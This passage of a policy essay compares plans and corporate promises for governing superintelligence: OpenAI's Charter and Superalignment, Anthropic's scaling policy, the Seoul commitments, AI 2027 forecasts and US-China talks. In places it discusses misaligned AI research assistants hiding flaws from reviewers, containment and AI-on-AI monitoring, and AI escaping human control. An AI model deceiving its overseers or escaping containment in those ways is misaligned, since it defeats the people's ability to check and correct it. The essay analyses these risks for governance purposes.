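OpenAI's loss of control in July illustrates the weakness of the second argument, because the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. As models become too capable for the argument from inability to hold, developers will have to rely on the other three, and each has a gap that its proponents acknowledge.

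The paper is therefore a serious answer to the charge for AI at about the level of top human experts. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work and call the paper a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". They also leave out governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work because one company's caution achieves little if another races ahead.

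Shah and colleagues argue that planning for superintelligence can be deferred because capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute and research effort, so developers can prepare for the next few steps and leave later ones until they are nearer. But growth can be smooth in this sense and still speed up, leaving less time for each step. Chan and colleagues estimate that in an intelligence explosion the first three doublings of software quality would take about ten and a half months, the next three under five months, and the three after that about two. A team that always planned three doublings ahead would go from having most of a year to prepare to having about two months. Shah and colleagues recognise this danger, which is why they expect AI to do more of the safety work.

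### The other developers

Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks that describe how they assess and limit dangerous capabilities. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute welcomed the detail in Meta's framework, including its provisions on loss of control, but asked for auditing and measurable thresholds. xAI's thresholds are not connected to release decisions, and the reviewers found no evidence that the company has a meaningful safety team.

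Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no framework. The institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese regulation, which relies less on voluntary company documents than the American system does. The reviewers still called it "complete passivity" for a company building very advanced AI to leave everything to government guidance. They credited Z.ai with some safety research and with precautions around its internal use of models, and Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' misbehaviour.

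Mistral, the French developer, has no published framework either. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it replied that the institute's criteria do not suit its approach, because it releases models that anyone can download and modify. This is a fair objection to some indicators, since a company cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer. But releasing models this way makes the question about superintelligence harder for Mistral to answer, because it could not withdraw a dangerous model after release.

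### Whether anyone could write the plan yet

Developers can reasonably say that nobody can specify how to align a system that does not exist. Shah and colleagues say that safety research faces the evidence dilemma too. They concentrate on methods that developers can test on current models, because theoretical approaches that might give stronger guarantees may not be ready in time.

The AI Futures Project answers that planning is worthwhile even if the plan turns out to be wrong. The American military plans in great detail for a war over Taiwan without knowing how one would begin, and public health agencies do the same for pandemics. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because military planners know roughly what the weapons can do.

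The disagreement shrinks if we separate the technical method for aligning a superintelligence from the rules for using it. Nobody can yet write down the method, but a company could already write down what evidence it would require before training a superintelligence, who would judge that evidence, and what it would do if the evidence never came. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. Alignment researchers have no comparable calculation, so a plan needs to cover what happens if they still have none when the system is ready to train.

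Much of what the reviewers found missing is of this second kind. They could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They wanted OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Both problems can be fixed without a scientific discovery, so the difficulty of predicting superintelligence does not excuse leaving them unfixed.

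### Using AI to align AI

When critics ask how developers will solve the technical problem, developers often answer that AI will do much of the work. Shah and colleagues treat this as a way to speed up alignment research but say it should not be the main aim. They contrast their position with OpenAI's earlier focus on automating the research. Bowman's checklist at Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both depend on AI doing much of the work.

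The obvious objection is that the AIs doing the research might themselves be misaligned, which Astral Codex Ten calls a "bootstraps problem". Plan A's main answer is containment. The connections out of each data centre would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the research AIs did.

Containment stops an AI system from escaping, but it does not make the system's research correct. If 5% of its results had a serious hidden flaw and human reviewers caught four in five of these, about 1% of the accepted results would still be flawed. If a safety case needed 100 accepted results to be sound, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all were sound would be about 35%. If the system hid its flaws well enough that reviewers caught only one in five, the chance would fall below 2%. Real research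 has some protection against this, because separate lines of evidence can support the same conclusion. But the example shows why a huge increase in research labour helps only if people can check the results.

Some alignment research is easy to check. For example, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether an AI system finds it. Claims that a method will keep working on systems stronger than any that exist are much harder to check, and these claims matter most for superintelligence.

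Using AI to align AI is therefore part of a plan if the developer says which tasks it would hand over, how people would check the work and how long it would wait if the checks failed. Otherwise, the developer has only postponed the question. Plan A answers it more fully than Bowman's checklist, partly because its treaty would give rivals a reason to check one another's work.

### The developers' replies

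Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because stronger models also tend to follow their users' intentions better. That is encouraging about the average case. But Nolan notes that a stronger model can do more harm when it departs from those intentions, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled for being less honest than its predecessor, is a recent exception to the trend.

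Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is advancing faster than society's understanding of its risks. He proposes rigorous testing, international coordination and an industry-wide standards body. These measures would help with the governance half of the problem, which his researchers had left open, but a standards body couldn't set a standard for safe superintelligence without knowing what one looks like.

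Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make things much worse and that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so they disagree mainly about stronger ones. Hubinger's admission supports Mowshowitz on those systems, and Hubinger works at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. Amodei has promised to stop if development became unsafe, but he could keep that promise without a plan for superintelligence, as long as Anthropic stopped before reaching it. He has not said how close Anthropic could come before stopping.

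## How earlier plans fared

Amodei's promise to stop if AI development became unsafe resembles several earlier promises, some of which are old enough to judge. Since 2017, researchers and companies have planned to build only a limited AGI, step aside for a safer rival, reserve computing power for safety or pause at a threshold. *AI 2027* is a forecast, but its accuracy matters here because the same group wrote Plan A.

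### MIRI's minimal aligned AGI

In 2017 MIRI hoped that careful developers would build a "minimal aligned AGI", a system just capable enough to help end what MIRI called the acute risk period, the time when some developer might cause a catastrophe by building an AGI that nobody can control. MIRI had already lowered its ambitions by then, from a "Sovereign", an AI that would act on its own for humanity's benefit, to an AGI that would only carry out particular tasks.

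Nobody has built a minimal aligned AGI. To build one, developers would have to be able to choose its goals and limit its abilities, and MIRI's researchers now argue that nobody can choose an AI's goals. Companies have still made AI much more capable by training larger models that they only partly understand.

MIRI's proposed halt has much the same purpose as the 2017 plan, to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. But governments would now do the job that MIRI once hoped to do with the help of an aligned machine. This removes the need for an early breakthrough in alignment but makes the plan depend on cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

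### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

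OpenAI has never invoked this clause. Anthropic was the most obvious candidate for its help, but OpenAI treated Anthropic as a competitor from early on. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This did not break the promise, because Anthropic was not clearly close to AGI, but it suggests how OpenAI might react to a rival that was close.

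The promise also leaves OpenAI to decide for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI, and a company that is losing a race has good reasons to doubt the winner. OpenAI was more precise in a clause of its agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make their AGI clause workable. Documents reported in 2024 defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI. They apparently dropped the clause in April 2026. The promise to step aside never had a similar test or panel.

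It is not clear whether OpenAI's promise to stop and assist still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, lists new principles without it, and *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concludes that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August. Delaware's attorney general had also made the Charter a condition of accepting OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and according to Delaware News (2025), the new company has to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring.

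Altman's new principles say OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems before "proceeding further". This is closer to the shared limits OpenAI proposed in November than to its 2018 promise, under which it would have stopped competing.

### The six-month pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories, who included Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop.

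No leading developer paused in response to the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched the AI company xAI later that year, which later trained Grok 4. The letter was unenforceable, and any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind.

Critics of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause objected that a pause would achieve little. Amodei repeated this objection in September 2026, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time to agree on protocols, and developers could have worked on rules for audits or incident reports without stronger models. Six months would have been enough to begin that work, though not to pass major laws.

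### Superalignment and a fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (quoted in Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, July 2023). OpenAI admitted it had no way to control a superintelligence, and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

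The team lasted less than a year. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said its compute never came close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

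One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which would have required very different amounts of compute in the first year.

| Reading of the promise | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20% | 20% |
| An equal part every year | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

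*Shares are of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.*

On the third reading, OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping its promise on the day it disbanded the team. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, so it shrank as a share of OpenAI's total compute as that total grew. If the total had tripled every year, the promised 20% would have been less than 1% of it after three years.

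The promise failed partly because of competition for chips and office politics inside OpenAI. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and when Altman returned, the team lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage got worse after that, but one said it had existed from the start.

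Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for compute. OpenAI broke up the team when about 25 people remained and moved them to other work. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Google DeepMind made a similar choice, for respectable reasons. But this was a different plan from solving superintelligence alignment in advance, and OpenAI did not set a new date for doing that.

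### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

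The policy achieved some of its aims. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being sure its models had crossed the threshold. In its account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says the cost was reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the idea influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

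Anthropic also revised the policy several times before it gave up the pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three. An ability to replicate autonomously would lead to more tests, not automatically to stricter safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the tests for the next level by the time it reached the current one |
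| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand any sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew the unconditional pledge to pause |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic, for example, found that quarterly assessments left too little time to improve the tests. But together the changes show how a company can reduce its obligations step by step as it gets closer to having to meet them.

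The first of three reasons Anthropic gave for the February rewrite was that the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

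Second, governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security against hostile states "currently not possible".

These reasons reflected a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better if all were careful, but any company that was careful alone would lose. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

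This argument has some force, since a pause by one company might reduce the overall risk very little. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, because that is when a company will be most tempted to continue. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it withdrew the pledge, so the pledge was never tested.

The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In the first case, the delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. Its six-week delay in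 the autumn was a discretionary pause of this kind.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly promised that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In its framework, each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

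Several of the leading companies published frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai still had none, more than a year after the deadline. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check than the promise to publish a framework, because each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. Anthropic's 2026 policy also fits awkwardly with the promise about dangerous models, because it leaves open the possibility that the company will continue when its rivals do.

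### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", which is how fast the quantity grew as a percentage of how fast the AI 2027 scenario predicted it would grow. They averaged the scores within each category of prediction, then combined the categories to get an overall pace of about 65%.

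The grouping affects the result. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. If the seven compute predictions had all scored 100%, the other eight would have averaged about 53%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figure because they care more about what AI can do with compute than about how much of it companies have.

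| Measure | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Several plans depend on how close the race is. Aschenbrenner would use part of a lead to work on safety, and Anthropic's first commitment to delay applies only while the company has a lead. A company with a two-month lead could not delay for long under either.

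The weakest category, with a score of 17%, was the speed-up that AI gives to software research. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, attributes the score mostly to a change in the starting estimate. The AI Futures Project had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In the scenario, the speed-up reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate is similar, with Anthropic improving its models nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but it covers overall progress and not software research alone.

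By July 2026 the group put the overall pace closer to 75%, a new estimate that happens to match the plain average from February. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace gives new dates.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
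| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, which moved the dates in the last row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own February forecasts for the full automation of coding were later still, with Kokotajlo expecting it in 2029 and Lifland in the early 2030s.

Most of the scenario's descriptions also held up. It predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, credits it with foreseeing the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But the forecasters graded themselves, and some of their predictions were easy. The grades also cover only 2025, before the scenario's most dramatic events, so it could be right about revenue and coding agents but wrong about whether AI will escape human control.

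### Which promises held

| Promise | Did the test come? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would step aside for a safer project | No | Still in the Charter but missing from the 2026 principles |
| Superalignment would get 20% of secured compute | Yes | OpenAI broke it, according to Kahn's sources |
| Anthropic would add stricter safeguards for stronger models | Yes, in May 2025 | Anthropic kept it |
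| Anthropic would pause without adequate safeguards | No | Anthropic withdrew it |
| Seoul signatories would publish frameworks | Yes, in February 2025 | Several did, but Mistral and Z.ai did not |
| Seoul signatories would not build models with intolerable risks | Not publicly | Unknown |

Companies were better at keeping promises that required little sacrifice. Publishing a framework or filtering questions about weapons does not put a company far behind its rivals, but giving up chips or months of training might. Competition was the stated reason for withdrawing the pause pledge and part of the reason Superalignment failed. Technical change did more than competition to undermine MIRI's 2017 plan and Anthropic's thresholds, because models improved faster than the methods for controlling or testing them.

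It also helped when outsiders could check whether a company had kept its promises. There was no agreed way to calculate the share of computing power OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, and no outsider was assigned to judge when OpenAI's promise to step aside should take effect. It was easier to check whether companies had published their frameworks by the Seoul deadline. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are a partial exception, since the company judged its own models and still acted before it was certain the safeguards were needed.

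These are only a few cases, and broken promises tend to attract more attention than ones a company quietly keeps. The untested promises are not evidence of bad faith, because nobody knows what OpenAI would do if a careful rival were about to build AGI. The record gives more reason to doubt promises that require sacrifice and depend on a company's own judgement than to doubt company promises in general.

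### The return of pausing

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work, whereas the 2023 signatories had wanted every laboratory to stop at once. The attack on Hugging Face had given companies a reason to stop that they did not have in 2023. Sanders and Casar also proposed a compulsory pause, much like the moratorium that the 2023 signatories wanted as a fallback.

A coordinated pause now also faces a legal obstacle. In September, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for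 one. Companies that announce a joint slowdown to reassure the public may therefore be giving plaintiffs evidence against them. A company that pauses alone avoids that risk, but seven months before the lawsuit Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise to do so.

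## What the plans assume about time, alignment and cooperation

Even if everyone kept their promises, a plan could fail because its authors had misjudged how soon AI will become dangerous, how hard alignment is, or who will cooperate. The table lists the main plans' assumptions on these points. Assumptions the authors have stated are in plain text, and those their proposals imply are in italics.

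| Plan | When AI becomes dangerous | How hard alignment is | Whose cooperation is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Smarter-than-human AI, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s | May take decades | The United States and China from the start, then other countries |
| ControlAI | *Soon enough to justify immediate bans* | *Hard enough to justify a 20-year ban* | One country at a time, then an international system |
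| Aguirre | *Within a few years* | Unsolved, though AGI at expert level might be manageable | The United States and China, each for its own reasons |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence by 2030 | *Solvable with some extra months of work* | American companies and allies, with an offer to China once it is losing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | *Soon enough that states should prepare now* | *Too hard to do in a hurry* | No treaty at first, *but rivals must read each other's threats correctly* |
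| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal | Probably solvable within about a decade, with AI's help | The United States and China, then every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain |
| OpenAI | AI may rapidly improve training methods from 2027 | *Solvable in steps*, though even aligned AI might escape control | Other frontier developers and governments |
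| Amodei (Anthropic) | Agents able to take over the internet, by September 2027 | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | Congress and other frontier companies, then China if possible |
| Bengio and colleagues | AI better than people in many critical fields, possibly this decade or next | May need breakthroughs | Mainly national governments |
| Chan and colleagues | Months-long AI research projects, perhaps by mid-2028 | Overseeing AI with AI is unsolved | Competing states |

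Amodei's date can be earlier than Aschenbrenner's without the two disagreeing about the pace of progress, because the dates refer to different things. The kind of botnet Amodei fears would need much less than superintelligence.

### How soon

The authors' disagreements have little to do with when they expect superintelligence. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expect it by about 2030 if nobody slows down, but he wants the United States to win the race and they want it to make a deal with China. The expected date matters more for whether governments have time to carry out a plan.

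In February, Kokotajlo did not expect AI to automate coding until 2029. By late July, his median estimate for automating all AI research and development, a harder milestone, was the end of 2028, according to an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Lifland's February forecast for coding was later than Kokotajlo's, although the two had just graded the same scenario together.

Measured progress fits the earlier dates better, as long as the recent trend holds. If the best systems can now do AI research tasks that take an expert eight hours, a month-long project of about 160 hours is 20 times as long, or 4.3 doublings away. If task length keeps doubling every three months, as it has since 2024, AI would reach month-long projects around January 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach them around June 2029.

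Finishing separate projects is still easier than running a laboratory, where someone has to choose the projects and notice when a result is wrong. METR's November estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work is more direct evidence, but it covers only one company. Google may be seeing something similar. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

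Sceptics expect shortages of data and computing power to slow AI progress. Kokotajlo replies that people have repeatedly predicted that progress was about to stall, and that developers got past each named obstacle within a couple of years. He thinks the most serious remaining obstacle may be that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. This matters less for AI research, because developers can generate large amounts of data for it.

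If Kokotajlo's median is right, a government that started today would have about two years. MIRI's schedule allows that long just to register the smallest clusters. Slower progress would make other strategies possible, such as one Parikh calls immunization, in which governments and companies build defences against AI-enabled attacks faster than attackers improve. He thinks it needs fairly long timelines and, above all, a gradual rise in capability.

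### How hard alignment is

The laboratories' own findings count against the most optimistic view, that existing methods are nearly enough. Anthropic postponed its next model because it wanted better alignment and security than it had achieved, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor, and reports that its models have become harder to monitor. But these findings do not settle the argument between Amodei and MIRI, who both expect today's models to misbehave but disagree about whether fixing those models would teach anyone how to align much stronger ones.

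There is much less evidence on whether AI can do the alignment research itself. The closest examples from the laboratories' recent work are in security, such as the flaws OpenAI's agents found in the company's systems. Researchers can check an escape route by trying it, but they can't check a superintelligence's alignment that way.

Kokotajlo thinks that a few months would not be enough, even with AI's help. A capable but misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on finding and fixing problems one at a time. They might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to change the design and retrain. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years.

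Those researchers would do 100 billion years of thinking in each calendar year. Even if 99.9% of it were wasted, 100 million years would remain, so his conclusion depends much less on their number than on his condition that they are aligned and not deceiving anyone, which alignment research has to establish. Someone could accept the rest of his argument and still prefer MIRI's halt because they doubt that people could check this condition.

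Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Overall, he thinks the world will not solve alignment in time, partly because he and his co-authors give anything like Plan A only a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are almost the same, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI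 Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda on 10 November and said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi spoke more generally, saying he wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

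The military agreement could conflict with parts of Plan A. Giving an aligned AI control of nuclear missiles, or letting AI destroy a cheating country's chips as Davidson suggests, would remove people from decisions that the two presidents have just said people must make.

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI development. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

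Xi is more open to international rules, but he also wants countries to share open-source AI. This partly fits Plan A, under which companies would publish their algorithms. If he wants developers to release the weights of their strongest models too, that would conflict with one of the plan's main safeguards.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to a deal. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Kokotajlo also argues that governments have a stronger reason to restrain themselves than they had with nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI might turn on it or help its president become a dictator.

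He models Plan A on the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would talk constantly, even while each side spied on the other. The wartime allies had a common enemy, however. A similar alliance now would require both presidents to fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other, and Trump called AI "almost completely good" in the same speech in Shenzhen. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

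### The White House accord

American companies have accepted somewhat more than the government has. On 29 September six of them signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

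On 3 December, the White House and the companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to have the internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

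The accord has deadlines, which make it easier to check than most earlier promises. It also covers training, but it does not limit how fast the companies may improve their models. The companies will also write the standards that their auditors apply. Anthropic had already accepted outside evaluators and OpenAI had proposed safety cases, so the accord may change practices more at the other companies.

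The US government is also considering some of what Aguirre wants. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is examining whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for harm, and is due to report around the start of February. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several companies. Its chairman, also a vice chair of the force, has warned against companies using safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors, so he is likely to be sceptical of the licensing that Aguirre and Sanders propose.

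### Where the preferred plan changes

If the United States and China would both keep a verified agreement, and the best plan is the one that delays AI least while leaving enough time to solve alignment, then which plan is best depends on how much extra time alignment needs.

| Extra time needed | Least restrictive plan that provides it |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Amodei's waiting period between models |
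| 1 year | Larsen and Dean's limit on research compute |
| 10 years | Plan A |
| 50 years | MIRI's halt |

The choice between Plan A and a halt also depends on whether stronger AI would help with the research. If it would not, even someone who thinks 10 years is enough should prefer the halt, because Plan A would add a large stock of chips and more capable models without speeding up the research.

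Now suppose instead that alignment needs five extra years, and vary who cooperates.

| Who cooperates | Best plan available | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Deterrence by sabotage | 1–2 years, on Lifland's estimates |
| American companies, under American law | A limit on research compute | About 1 year |
| The United States and China, with inspections | Plan A | About 10 years |

Only the verified deal provides five years. The other plans can at most gain time to negotiate such a deal, which is how Larsen and Dean would use their year. If alignment took only three months, the United States might not need China's agreement. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner's plan could work if alignment were solved within that lead and nobody sabotaged the project, but it would fail if alignment took two years.

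Beliefs about alignment also affect cooperation. Evidence that alignment is hard would make a slowdown both more necessary and easier to negotiate. An accident could have the same effect if leaders blamed the technology and not just the company involved.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

One way to separate these disagreements is to ask whether two authors would still disagree if they accepted the same facts.

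MIRI and the AI Futures Project both think racing is far too dangerous, and their disagreements are mostly factual. They differ on how long an agreement would last and whether systems near human level could safely help with alignment. Experiments could partly answer the second question if AI systems produced alignment research that people could check. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks disagree about what China would do if the United States pulled ahead. This is also a factual question, but it is much harder to test because trying it could start a war.

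OpenAI and the AI Futures Project disagree on values, so they would differ even over a system that both accepted was aligned. The AI Futures Project would eventually let AI hold some of the state's most dangerous powers, with no way for people to take them back. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

MIRI and Anthropic differ over how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues at MIRI call even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and still works at Anthropic. This may partly be another disagreement about facts, since he may believe the risk would be higher if careful people left the leading companies. But Amodei also gives the benefits of AI as a reason not to pause, and people who agreed on the risk could still disagree about how much risk those benefits justify.

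Aguirre and Aschenbrenner disagree about who has the right to decide whether to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would have the United States and its allies build it first and then offer terms to everyone else. Aguirre would want a public discussion and then an agreement among governments before anyone raised the caps, even if the American-led project were certain to be safe.

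## Where each plan would break

Each of the ten main plans has one step with little or no support. The table lists that step, the most likely way it would fail, and what its authors would do if it did.

| Plan | Step the rest depends on | What would make it fail | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | The United States and China keep agreeing | One withdraws, or vetoes an inspection of its own sites | Sanctions, then force |
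| ControlAI | Other powers copy the first country's ban | A rival thinks it can control superintelligence | Export controls, in the American bill |
| Aguirre | China puts locks in the chips it makes | Beijing decides it wants superintelligence | The United States may lift its own pause |
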